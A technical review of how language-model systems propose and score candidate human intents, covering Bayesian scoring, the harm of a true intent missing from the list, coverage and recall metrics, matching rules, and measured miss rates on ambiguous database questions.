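# Missing intents in the hypothesis sets that language models propose

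## Language models as proposers of human intents

Intent inference is the task of working out what a person wants done from what they say and do. An intent here is what the person wants, stated precisely enough to distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, one possible intent behind the request "clean up this folder" is "delete the temporary files." Software assistants and household robots constantly have to infer intents because people leave out much of what they mean.

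One family of systems infers a person's intent in two stages. First, a large language model (a program that generates text after training on very large amounts of it) lists a handful of candidate intents. This model, together with its prompt and sampling settings, is the proposer. Then a scorer, often the same model with a different prompt, weighs each candidate against the evidence. The proposer has covered the true intent if it is among the candidates. Otherwise the case is a miss, which better scoring cannot correct.

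### Why Bayes' rule needs a list

Many of these systems score by Bayes' rule, the formula from probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, or by some approximation to it. For a list of candidates $C$ and a piece of evidence $e$, the probability of intent $i$ is

$$P(i \mid e) = \frac{P(i)\,P(e \mid i)}{\sum_{j \in C} P(j)\,P(e \mid j)}$$

$P(i)$ is the prior, the probability of intent $i$ before observing the evidence $e$. $P(e \mid i)$ is the likelihood, the probability that someone with intent $i$ would say or do $e$. The denominator sums $P(e \mid i)P(i)$ over every candidate on the list, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. The rule therefore divides all belief among the listed intents and has no term for an intent missing from the list.

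Researchers used to write the list of possible goals themselves. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) models a person and a robot who cross a maze to fetch one of four coloured gems. Each gem starts with probability 1/4. After each move, the program multiplies each gem's probability by the probability that a team heading for that gem would make that move, and then normalises. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, only supplies the likelihood of the person's spoken instruction. A sequel, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), infers beliefs as well as goals, again with four gems and with a set of possible beliefs small enough for exact calculation. Its language model only translates English sentences into logical formulas. An advantage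 of such set-ups is that the true goal cannot be missing from the list, because the experimenters put it there.

Outside the maze, nobody can list every possible goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that the same kitchen ingredients can go into countless recipes. They tested their cooking robot once with a closed list of 30 goals and once with no list, and the second condition is closer to a real kitchen. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, raise the same problem with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a standard mathematical model of a machine that helps a person whose goal it does not know, because the designer has to list the possible goals in advance. Their example is a shopper who begins with "buy cake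 ingredients", narrows it to "vanilla cake for 12", adds "no dairy" when asked, and later names brands. The number of such goals grows quickly, since twenty independent yes-or-no preferences are enough to define more than a million different shopping trips.

Exact inference over a person's possible intents requires a list of those intents as well as computing time. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied a game in which an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling out of lettered blocks. They ran exact Bayesian inference over every English word the blocks allowed, between 145 and 807 words depending on the round. The computation grows in proportion to the number of words, so several hundred words take a lot of computation but are feasible. A dictionary lists English words, but there is no equivalent list of the dinners someone might want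 to make or the ways they might want a folder cleaned up.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that earlier models of human goal inference assumed a small, fixed set of goals and didn't explain how people think of those goals. Their proposer was an n-gram model, a simple statistical model that completes half-built words by predicting each letter from the few before it. A large language model can similarly propose intents written as sentences. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, explain that they use one because researchers often had to define the hypothesis space by hand, whereas a model with broad training can generate plausible hypotheses for new scenarios. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, likewise replace the manual list with a small set of hypotheses that a language model writes for each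 problem.

Switching to a language model makes missing intents much harder to see. A designer who types in 30 recipes knows which ones are missing, but a language model writes a new list for every request, and each list looks sensible.

### From evidence to an action or a question

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that illustrates most of the procedure. A language model reads the conversation so far, which is the evidence, and proposes intents in plain language. It proposes five when the task is to answer an ambiguous question. The number is a design choice; Gelpí and colleagues used a list of 20.

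The next step is to merge duplicates, since a language model can write one intent in several phrasings. In the block game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues merge identical words and add up their weights. When intents are written as sentences, a designer needs a rule for when two phrasings count as one intent. The distinct intents that remain are the candidate set. The weight of a merged intent should depend on how the repetition arose. If the draws are independent and roughly follow the prior, an intent that turns up in three of four draws should probably get a higher prior. If the model wrote a single list and three of its four lines are rewordings of one intent, the repetition reflects only phrasing and should count for little.

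Each distinct intent then gets a prior and a likelihood. The simplest prior is uniform. Gelpí and colleagues use one for their main results, though they also tried priors that the language model generated. For the likelihood, REVOIR has a language model rate in words how consistent each intent is with the conversation. A system could instead use the probability that the model assigns to the user's exact words, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues warn that typos and text length often sway this probability. Normalising then gives a posterior over the candidate set.

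The last step is choosing whether to act or ask a question. REVOIR scores possible actions against every listed intent and averages the scores by posterior probability. To estimate the value of a question, it draws an intent from the posterior, simulates the answer a user with that intent would give, updates the posterior, and calculates how much better the next action would be. It asks only if the expected value of asking, minus the burden on the user, exceeds the value of acting immediately. Other designs use simpler tests. Ghose and colleagues' robot asks when its uncertainty about the goal outweighs the burden of interrupting, which is highest just after the previous question. *BALAR* (2026) picks the question with the highest mutual information, the one whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the intent.

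A missing intent can also keep a system from asking a useful question. The simulated user in REVOIR always holds one of the listed intents, so a question that would expose an unlisted intent but draw the same answer from every listed one scores no higher than acting immediately. An uncertainty test has a similar weakness, because a robot that puts nearly all its probability on one wrong dish registers low uncertainty and does not ask.

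Such systems can still do well on average. On ADAPT, a simulated household in which an assistant must cook to a user's hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when its prompt contained example users. A rival trained specifically for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. But REVOIR's success rate doesn't show how many of the unsatisfied preferences were never on its list and how many were on the list but lost out later.

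### The first hypotheses in thought-tracing

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes its proposer and scorer in enough detail to follow the first step exactly. Its method, thought-tracing, tracks what a character in a text believes and wants. The characters come from benchmark stories and dialogues, so they differ from a user making a request, but the mechanism is the same.

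The method first turns the text into a sequence of states and actions, and a language model infers what the character perceived at each point. The proposer then receives the first state, action and perception, and writes four hypotheses about the character's mental state. Each starts with a weight of 1/4. Kim and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, so the model always outputs its most probable next word or word fragment. Running the step again should therefore produce the same four hypotheses and not add any that were missing.

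If the first step contains an action, the scorer runs immediately. For each hypothesis, the language model rates how likely the character would be to take that action, using six options from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". Kim and colleagues found this more accurate and more stable than using the model's internal probabilities. The program converts the six options to numbers and rescales the four results so that they sum to 1.

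The equal starting weights do not account for how readily the proposer produces each hypothesis. The standard correction, called an importance weight, divides a hypothesis's score by the probability that the proposer would generate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this in the block game. Kim and colleagues leave it out because most commercial interfaces do not return the probabilities it requires. The omission probably skews the balance among the four hypotheses, but the correction would not add a missing one, because a hypothesis that was never proposed has no weight to correct.

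The other feature is the rescaling. Suppose all four hypotheses are wrong and the scorer rates the action "very unlikely" under each. After rescaling, each hypothesis goes forward with weight 1/4, the same weight it would have if the scorer had rated the action "very likely" under all four.

### A folder and a backup drive

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of a missing intent. A person types "clean up this folder", and the proposer lists two intents, "delete temporary files" and "sort into subfolders", each with a prior of 0.5. The person then connects a backup drive. People with either intent would rarely do that, so the likelihood is 0.02 for deleting temporary files and 0.01 for sorting into subfolders. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.01 and 0.005, and dividing these by their sum, 0.015, gives posteriors of 0.67 and 0.33.

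The person actually wants to move old files to the backup. Under that intent, connecting the drive has a likelihood of 0.4. Adding the intent to the list with a prior of 0.2, and giving the other two priors of 0.4 each, changes the posterior greatly.

| Intent | Likelihood | Prior, short list | Posterior, short list | Prior, full list | Posterior, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
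| Sort into subfolders | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Move old files to the backup | 0.4 | not listed | none | 0.2 | 0.87 |

With the short list, the system is two-thirds confident that it should delete files the person may want to keep. A less cautious system would start deleting them, while a more cautious one would first ask whether to delete or sort them, and the person could at least answer "neither".

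The posterior does not show that an intent may be missing. If both likelihoods on the short list were multiplied by 40, to 0.8 and 0.4, the two intents would explain the evidence well, but the posterior would still be 0.67 and 0.33. Normalising keeps the ratio between the candidates and discards how well any of them fits. That information is in the denominator, which is 0.015 in the original case and 0.6 in the multiplied one. A designer who keeps the denominator has at least a hint that the list may be incomplete.

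Low probability of the evidence under every proposed intent is a weaker sign that the true intent is missing than it seems, because specific evidence is improbable even under the true intent. The chance that a user types one exact twelve-word sentence is tiny whatever the user wants. A low probability is informative only when compared with the probability that a correct intent would normally give to evidence of that kind, and an assistant usually doesn't have that figure.

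Missing an intent is very different from giving it a low prior. In this example, the backup intent would still rank first with a prior of only 0.03, because its likelihood is so much higher than those of the other two. Leaving it off the list is equivalent to giving it a prior of zero, so its posterior would be zero however high its likelihood.

### Errors that resemble a miss

A system can also pick the wrong intent even when the right one is on its list. Experiments by Gelpí and colleagues show two ways this can happen, using a character in a puzzle instead of a real user. The character walks through rooms towards one of three restaurants, Chinese, Mexican or Japanese, and has to reach the last room to see whether the Japanese one is open. It walks to the last room, turns back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written 20 hypotheses about the character's tastes, and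 every method used this list.

When the Japanese restaurant is closed, the hypothesis that best fits the character's walk is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. Gelpí and colleagues' method, which estimates how likely each move would be under each hypothesis and then updates, gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when prompted for the whole posterior directly, which is below the 5% each hypothesis starts with under a uniform prior. The best explanation was already among the proposed hypotheses, so the error came from scoring them.

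When the Japanese restaurant is open, the same walk is puzzling. The character may be choosing at random, according to its plans for after lunch, or just for convenience. All three hypotheses are on the list, and the method gave them a combined 41.8%. A better scorer would not help much, because the walk does not distinguish between them. The system needs more evidence, such as the answer to a question.

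Some systems discard candidates early, which makes a scoring error hard to distinguish from a miss. Zhang and colleagues' system removes hypotheses that look unlikely before the main calculation, and Ma and colleagues' system drops the lowest-ranked goals as the dialogue proceeds. If the true intent is discarded this way, the final list looks the same as if the proposer had never generated it, even though the error was in the scoring.

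When the true intent is known, adding it to the list by hand and scoring again shows whether the problem is a missing intent, the scorer, or thin evidence. In the folder example, the backup intent was absent and received a posterior of 0.87 once added, which identifies a miss. If it had already been on the list with a low posterior despite fitting the evidence well, the scorer would be at fault. If it had tied with other candidates that explained the evidence equally well, the evidence would be too thin to distinguish them. An intent can be both missing and badly scored, in which case adding it to the list without fixing the scorer would not change what the assistant does.

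## What counts as covering an intent

To tell a miss from a scoring error, as in the folder example, we need to know whether the true intent was on the list. Anyone can check two candidates by eye, but an experiment with hundreds of requests needs an answer key with the intent or intents behind each request, a rule for deciding whether a candidate matches an intent in the key, and a formula for turning matches into a rate. Each of these choices can change the rate considerably, so a claim that a model "covers 60% of intents" means little without all three.

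### Coverage, recall and precision

If each request has one true intent $i^*$, coverage is 1 when some candidate in the set $C$ matches $i^*$ and 0 otherwise. The coverage rate is the average coverage over requests.

Many datasets instead list several valid intents per request, because the words alone don't settle which one the person has. Let $V$ be the set of valid intents in the key, and let $M$ be the number of them that the matching rule pairs with a candidate, using each candidate at most once. For one request,

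$$\text{recall} = \frac{M}{|V|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{M}{|C|}$$

where $|V|$ and $|C|$ are the sizes of the two sets. Full coverage is 1 if $M = |V|$ and 0 otherwise. "At least one found" coverage is 1 if $M \geq 1$ and 0 otherwise.

The names vary between papers. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) uses "Full Interpretation Coverage" and "Single Interpretation Coverage" for the last two measures. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024), a benchmark of ambiguous questions put to databases, uses "AllFound" for full coverage.

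Suppose the key for "clean up this folder" contains three intents: delete temporary files, sort into subfolders, and move old files to the backup. The proposer writes four candidates: delete temporary files, sort into subfolders, rename the files by date, and change the folder's icon. Two of the four match, so $M = 2$.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 2 of 3 valid intents | 0.67 |
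| Precision | 2 of 4 candidates | 0.50 |
| Full coverage | 2 is less than 3 | 0 |
| At least one found | 2 is at least 1 | 1 |
| Coverage, if this user wants deletion or sorting | intent listed | 1 |
| Coverage, if this user wants the backup | intent not listed | 0 |

"At least one found" is the easiest of these measures to satisfy. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) reports that one earlier system found at least one valid reading for 87.8% of ambiguous questions, but every valid reading for only 30.5%. A proposer that always listed only the most obvious reading could score close to 100% on the first measure while missing the intent of every user who meant something else.

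Recall over many requests can be calculated by pooling the counts or by averaging the recall for each request. *EVAR* (Liu, Ji and Ping, 2026) measures "Intent Recall" on 300 crime stories by dividing the total number of matches by the total number of reference intents. This pooling gives more weight to stories with many reference intents. If a model finds the only intent in one story and one of four in another, pooling gives 2/5, or 0.40, while averaging the two recalls gives 0.63.

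### Recall and a random user's intent

It is tempting to read a recall of 0.67 as "two users in three will find their intent on the list". That reading assumes that users hold the valid intents equally often. Let $w_i$ be the share of users who hold valid intent $i$, with the shares adding up to 1, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the candidate set contains $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{random user covered}) = \sum_{i \in V} w_i z_i \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \sum_{i \in V} \frac{1}{|V|}\, z_i$$

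When the shares are equal, every $w_i$ is $1/|V|$ and the two sums are identical. The sums can also happen to agree for a particular list when the shares are unequal, but not for every list. A list that contains only intent $i$ has recall $1/|V|$ and covers a random user with probability $w_i$, so the sums agree on all such lists only if every share is $1/|V|$.

Suppose 80% of people who type "clean up this folder" want temporary files deleted, 15% want the files sorted and 5% want the backup. The list above includes deletion and sorting, so its recall is 0.67 and it covers 95% of users. A list with sorting and the backup also has a recall of 0.67 but covers only 20% of users. A list with only deletion has a recall of 0.33 but covers 80% of users.

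Both figures are valid, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Research on whether models represent a range of opinions mostly uses the equal-weight version deliberately. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which scores draft compromise statements with simulated lawmakers, counts each faction once so that a small faction affects the score as much as a large one. An assistant's designer would probably want both numbers, because the user-weighted rate predicts how often the assistant fails, and recall gives some indication of whether the failures fall on the same minority of users every time.

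The share of people who mean each reading is usually unknown. AMBROSIA, for example, lists the readings of each question but not how many people would mean each one. An answer key made of individual people's responses would preserve these frequencies, at least roughly. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) does this for open-ended writing, comparing model outputs with individual responses, including several with similar content, instead of with predefined categories.

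### Matching each candidate to one reference

The definition of $M$ lets each candidate count only once. Without that restriction, a single vague candidate such as "tidy the files" might match all three intents in the folder key and produce a recall of 1. Liu and colleagues give this reason for matching one-to-one, and add that it stops paraphrases from repeatedly matching the same reference.

A program greedily pairs candidate intents with reference intents. It converts each intent into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the similarity of every candidate to every reference. It then accepts pairs in order of decreasing similarity, skipping any pair in which either intent has already been matched. Pairs with a similarity below 0.8 never count.

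Greedy pairing can undercount the intents covered. Suppose candidate 1 has similarity 0.90 to reference A and 0.85 to reference B, while candidate 2 has 0.82 to A and 0.50 to B. Greedy pairing matches candidate 1 to A, which leaves candidate 2 with only B, below the threshold, so recall is 1/2. Matching candidate 1 to B and candidate 2 to A would give a recall of 1. Saparina and Lapata (2025) avoid this problem by using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the pairing with the highest total similarity. Their experiments use at most five candidates per request, so a computer could also try every pairing.

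### Matching rules and their errors

Databases allow the cleanest rule. In AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata run the model's query and the reference query and count a match if both return the same data, regardless of wording or query structure. A false match occurs when two different intents happen to give the same result. "Show screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract" might restrict both groups or only the editors, but if every screenwriter in the database has such a contract, both readings return the same names. The benchmark's databases include rows that make the readings return different results, and Saparina and Lapata report that false matches are rare. A false miss occurs when the model states a correct interpretation but writes a faulty query for it. In their later paper, they found such queries that added an unrequested ID field or did not run at all. Comparing results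 counts these as misses even though the model proposed the right intent.

Another rule reduces every intent to a canonical form, a standard notation in which equivalent intents should be identical. This works perfectly for logical formulas with a few variables, since two formulas are equivalent exactly when their truth tables are the same. For everyday requests, the form might be a set of slots such as action, object and deadline. Any detail without a slot is lost, which produces false matches. There are also false misses, when the program that fills in the slots doesn't recognise that two phrases are equivalent, such as "before noon" and "in the morning".

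Word overlap takes little compute and works on any text. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the candidate's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the candidate. But word overlap produces many false misses. Saparina and Lapata point out that "The early Polish state" and "Poland" would score 0% because they share no words, though they mean the same in context. The effect on scores can also differ between models. In their tests, one small reasoning model scored 18.2% on word overlap and 46.2% on recall according to a judge model, while a fine-tuned model of the same size scored 40.1% and 48.1%. Switching from word overlap to the judge shrank the gap between the two models from 22 points to 2, probably in part because the fine-tuned model had learned the dataset's style of answer.

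Keyword matching, by contrast, can be too lenient. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks for robots, counts an intent as covered if its keywords appear among the predictions. If the keywords are "glass" and "table", the prediction "put the glass on the table" would cover the intent "take the glass off the table". Embedding comparisons can be too lenient or too strict, depending on the similarity threshold. Liu and colleagues warn that a much lower threshold than theirs would match intents that share a topic but differ in meaning, while a very high one would reject valid paraphrases.

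A language model acting as judge recognises paraphrases far better, but its errors depend on its instructions and its size. The judge's prompt in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) defines two interpretations of a database question as the same if they would lead to logically equivalent queries. Asking only whether two intents are "similar" would probably let through many more false matches. Saparina and Lapata compared a judge with 4 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to one with 235 billion and found an average difference of 1.4% in judgement accuracy. The smaller judge was mostly stricter and produced false misses by rejecting some less obvious rewordings.

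The last option is to ask the person, since nobody else knows the intent directly. But people also make errors. A user may accept a candidate because it sounds reasonable or is close enough to end the conversation, and may reject a correct one because of an unfamiliar term. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a related measure for opinions in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They surveyed 1,208 people in the United States and counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it felt well represented by the model's response.

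Such ratings need a cut-off, and papers that build on the benchmark use different ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) requires a group's average to exceed 4 on a five-point scale, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* requires 3.75, so a group averaging 3.9 counts as covered under only the second. That paper also notes that longer texts could in principle inflate coverage. Similarly, a user who confirms a long candidate with several parts may agree with only one of them.

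A judge model can replace the survey. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between its judge's scores and the human scores, which supports using the judge to rank models. The correlation is weaker evidence that the judge's absolute coverage rates are accurate, because a judge that overestimated every model's coverage by the same amount would still rank the models correctly.

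### "Book travel" and the refundable morning train

Suppose a person wants to "book a refundable morning train" and the proposer lists "book travel". Whether this counts as a miss depends on how finely the matching rule distinguishes intents. Here are the word-overlap scores for four candidates, counting every word.

| Candidate | Word-overlap F1 | Would acting on it satisfy the person? |
|---|---|---|
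| Book travel | 0.29 | Only by luck |
| Book a morning train | 0.89 | Only if the ticket happens to be refundable |
| Book a non-refundable morning train | 0.80 | No |
| Reserve an AM rail ticket with free cancellation | 0 | Yes |

Word overlap ranks the only correct candidate last. It correctly rejects "book travel" at any sensible threshold, but only because the wording overlaps too little, so it would reject a good paraphrase too.

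The other rules also struggle with "book travel". Comparing results is unreliable because an agent given that instruction might buy the right ticket on one run and a flight on the next. A canonical form rejects the phrase if it has slots for transport, time and refunds, but accepts it if the only slot is the type of task. A judge model might accept or reject it unless its prompt specifies which details matter. Confirmation is the rule most likely to produce a false match here, because the person would truthfully answer yes to "Do you want me to book travel?"

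A reasonable standard is that a candidate covers an intent if anything that fulfils the candidate would also satisfy the person. If the person wants a refundable morning train, "book travel" doesn't meet this standard, because such a train would fulfil it but so would many bookings that would annoy them. "Book the 7:40 refundable train" does meet it, despite being more specific than the reference intent, provided the person doesn't mind which morning train they take. The right level of detail also depends on the decision the assistant has to make. If it only has to choose between opening a travel site and opening a calendar, "book travel" is precise enough.

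Granularity affects the key as well as the candidates. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi use the question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", where "over 18" could refer to age at diagnosis or age now, and the diagnosis could be the first or any. A coarse key that distinguishes only the two ages has two intents, while a fine one has up to four. A proposer that lists just "patients over 18 at diagnosis" has a recall of 1/2 on the coarse key. On a fine key with four intents, if the matching rule accepts this candidate, recall is 1/4 with one-to-one matching and 1/2 if one candidate may match two references. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's method for measuring a question's ambiguity has an explicit setting for granularity. Low values keep fine distinctions between readings, and high values merge neighbouring ones. In most coverage measures, this choice is implicit.

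### Where the answer key comes from

Only exhaustive enumeration gives an answer key that is complete by construction. It works for the block game and for puzzle benchmarks such as HypoSpace, though even there the key is complete only within the space the designer defined. The key for everyday requests has to come from another source.

Dataset authors can instead build the ambiguity in. For two of the three kinds of ambiguity in AMBROSIA, a program fills in templates to produce two queries, runs both to check that their results differ, and produces a template for the question. Human annotators then write a natural question and its two interpretations. For the third kind, vague questions, annotators with database experience write the queries on a simplified database. This gives each question a clean key of two or three readings, but only ones the authors planned for, so a model that proposes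 another sensible reading loses precision. Saparina and Lapata acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover every kind of ambiguity and that some of the human-written interpretations may be flawed.

Disagreement between annotators is easier to collect. If several people answer the same question differently, their answers can serve as the key, the set of valid answers. Saparina and Lapata (2025) train on keys that require only such answers. The readings come from real people, but a small group of annotators will miss uncommon ones. If 10% of people hold an intent, the chance that at least one of three annotators holds it is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. With twenty annotators, it's 88%. Some disagreements are also mistakes, which put invalid intents into the key.

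The person who made the request can supply the one true intent, which is what coverage in the strict sense requires. One person can't supply the intents needed to measure recall, because they don't know what others would have meant by the same words. They also may not have settled the details until someone asks, like Ma and colleagues' shopper, who mentions dairy only in reply to a question. The choice of people matters too. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for keys of opinions, whoever proposes and judges the entries shapes what the measure captures.

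An incomplete key can raise some measures and lower others. In the folder example, suppose some people do mean "rename the files by date". True recall and precision are then both 0.75, but the key gives a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.50. If renaming is instead invalid but the key's author forgot the backup, measured recall and full coverage both rise to 1, when the true values are 0.67 and 0. If the matching rule is accurate, an incomplete key can only lower precision and "at least one found" coverage, and can only raise full coverage. Recall can move either way. It is too high when the key omits the same intents that the proposer misses, which seems likely when the key and the proposals both contain mainly the obvious readings.

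Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation*, tried to repair an answer key. They took 948 ambiguous questions, pooled the two to six human-written interpretations of each with interpretations from models, and kept those that a Wikipedia passage could answer. On the original key, their system had a recall of 37.4% with GPT-4o, against 45.4% for a rival that wrote interpretations without consulting any documents. On the new key, their system had 57.3% and the rival 49.9%. It's hard to say how much of this reversal came from the key, because Lee and colleagues also changed the matching rule, from comparing interpretations with each other to checking them against passages. Adding a model's own outputs to the key may also favour that model. The Wikipedia check did show that keys can be too long as well as too short, since only about 65% of the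 human-written interpretations passed it.

### Why recall needs precision

A proposer can reach perfect recall by listing every possible intent, but a list that long can leave the true intent with a very low probability. In an invented example, the evidence has a likelihood of 0.4 under the true intent and 0.02 under every other candidate, and all candidates have equal priors. With three wrong candidates on the list, the true intent gets a posterior of 0.4/0.46, or 0.87. With a thousand, it gets 0.4/20.4, or 0.02. It still ranks first, but an assistant can hardly act on a 2% probability. A better prior would help, but building one would mean separating plausible intents from implausible ones, which is the proposer's job. The scorer also has to rate more than a thousand candidates, and if its ratings are noisy, a wrong candidate will probably rank first.

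In a realistic example from Lee and colleagues, a model without access to a company's documents may interpret "What is HP" as a question about Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter. Recall alone favours longer lists, but precision falls if the list includes Harry Potter and the company has no documents about him. For a similar purpose, AmbiK scores some of its tasks with a single number, the size of the overlap between the predicted and correct sets divided by the size of their union. For the folder example this is 2/5, or 0.40.

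Precision is also misleading when the key contains only the one true intent. A set of four candidates then has a precision of at most 0.25, however sensible the other three are, so rewarding precision would push a proposer towards a single guess. During training, Saparina and Lapata (2025) reward recall on ambiguous requests and precision on unambiguous ones. They argue that in safety-critical uses, listing some extra plausible interpretations is better than silently committing to a wrong one. That seems right for lists of about five. The simplest way to compare proposers fairly is to fix the number of candidates, since a recall of 0.8 is much easier to reach with fifty candidates than with five.

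## How often valid intents are missing

The most detailed miss rates come from experiments that let a model list at most five candidates. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata gave models an ambiguous question with a database or a passage of text, and asked for up to five interpretations with an answer to each. An interpretation of a question is narrower than most human goals, but these test sets have answer keys clean enough to count the missing interpretations.

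### Ambiguous questions put to a database

The main test uses 131 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, each with two or three valid readings (2.3 on average). For example, "What activities does each gym offer?" could refer to every gym's classes or only the classes that all the gyms share. The answer to "Who issued CD Special?" could be a bank, one of its branches, or both. The model is prompted to look for ambiguity and write a separate query for each reading. A reading counts as found if one of the queries returns the same data as its reference query.

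GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, found 45.6% of the valid readings at low reasoning effort and 50.3% at high effort. It found every valid reading for 11 of the 131 questions (8.4%) at low effort and 21 (16.0%) at high effort. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro found 49.5% of the valid readings, and found every one for 14.5% of the questions.

A recall of 50% is only slightly better than finding exactly one valid reading of every question, which would give a recall of about 45% on this test. GPT-5.4 usually wrote more than one query. Judging by its recall and precision, it wrote about two per question at low effort and two and a half at high effort, but only about one matched a valid reading. The rest were repeats, invalid readings, faulty queries for valid readings, or sensible readings that the answer key omits.

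These scores are still an improvement. When Saparina and Lapata released AMBROSIA in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o found 27.1% of the readings, with full coverage of 0.4%. The best model then, Meta's Llama 3 70B, reached 30.7% and 1.9%. The comparison is loose because the prompt and the selection of questions were different. Models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better still.

Longer reasoning helps less reliably. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, a large open model, found 37.3% of the readings, while the standard version found 46.2%. Saparina and Lapata examined the reasoning texts and saw that such models sometimes overlooked a reading entirely.

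The missing readings also follow a pattern. On questions where Llama 3 70B got at least one reading right, 98.2% of its predictions for phrases like "screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract" applied the contract to both groups. If a user meant that only the editors need the contract, their intent would almost always be missing. How much this matters depends on how many people intend the narrower reading.

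### Rewarding a model for listing every reading

The same paper introduces IntentRL, a method for training a much smaller model to list more readings. It starts from Qwen3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and uses reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With $M$, $V$ and $C$ defined as in the previous section, the score for a database question is

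$$R = \begin{cases} M/|V| & \text{if } |V| > 1 \\ M/|C| & \text{if } |V| = 1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a question has two valid readings. A list with one of them scores 0.5, and a list with both scores 1. Adding three bad guesses to the full list doesn't change its score. If the question has only one valid reading, adding three bad guesses to it lowers the score from 1 to 0.25. The prompt doesn't indicate which rule applies, so the model has to infer from the question and the database whether there is more than one reading.

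The model writes 16 responses to each training question, and the algorithm compares their scores. It skips questions where all the responses are right or all are wrong, because the scores don't differ. For questions about a passage, which have no query to run, the score is based on word overlap with the reference answers instead of an exact match.

With the same prompt, training raised the share of readings the model found in AMBROSIA's test questions from 22.5% to 82.4%, and its full coverage from 3.8% to 74.1%. Two other small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, reached a full coverage of 69.5% and 71.8% with the same method, so the result doesn't depend on one model family. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is less even, because IntentRL was trained on 1,026 ambiguous questions of the same three kinds as those in the test, whereas GPT-5.4 had only the prompt.

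Recall and full coverage depended heavily on the mix of training questions. Most of AMBROSIA's training questions are unambiguous, so Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous ones until they outnumbered the unambiguous ones three to one. Without this step, recall was 49.4% and full coverage 9.2%, because the model learned to give a single answer, which usually scored well. General-purpose models may list few readings for a similar reason, since most questions in their training data probably have one accepted answer, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

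A list of readings can also improve an assistant's clarifying questions. Saparina and Lapata had the untrained Qwen3 4B write an open-ended question, while a larger model played the users and gave as many different replies as it could. This procedure found 36.3% of the readings on AMBROSIA when the small model had no list, 31.8% when it first wrote its own poor list, and 74.6% when it was given IntentRL's list. However, IntentRL's list came with its queries, which the small model could copy.

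### Missing readings and faulty queries

In some of these misses, the model listed the reading but then wrote a faulty query for it. AMBROSIA can be used to estimate their share, because its unambiguous questions are the human-written interpretations themselves. One might be a request for all screenwriters, but only those editors on a work-for-hire contract. Since the intent is explicit, a model that fails on such a question has most likely written a faulty query.

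At high effort, GPT-5.4 answered 82.2% of the unambiguous questions correctly, so it failed on 17.8% of readings even when the question spelled them out. On the ambiguous questions, it missed 49.7% of the readings. If a query is no harder to write as part of a list than alone, faulty queries account for at most 17.8 of those 49.7 percentage points. Under that assumption, GPT-5.4 left between 32% and 50% of the valid readings off its list.

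The same calculation gives a range for the other models. The lower end is the gap between the two recalls, and the upper end is the value if no misses come from faulty queries.

| Model | Recall, ambiguous | Full coverage | Recall, unambiguous | Valid readings never listed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, low effort | 45.6% | 8.4% | 78.0% | 32–54% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 49.8% | 14.5% | 83.8% | 34–50% |
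| GPT-5.4, high effort | 50.3% | 16.0% | 82.2% | 32–50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.5% | 14.5% | 75.1% | 26–51% |
| Qwen3 235B, standard version | 46.2% | 18.3% | 74.1% | 28–54% |
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 22.5% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 0–78% |
| Qwen3 4B, after IntentRL | 82.4% | 74.1% | 88.7% | 6–18% |

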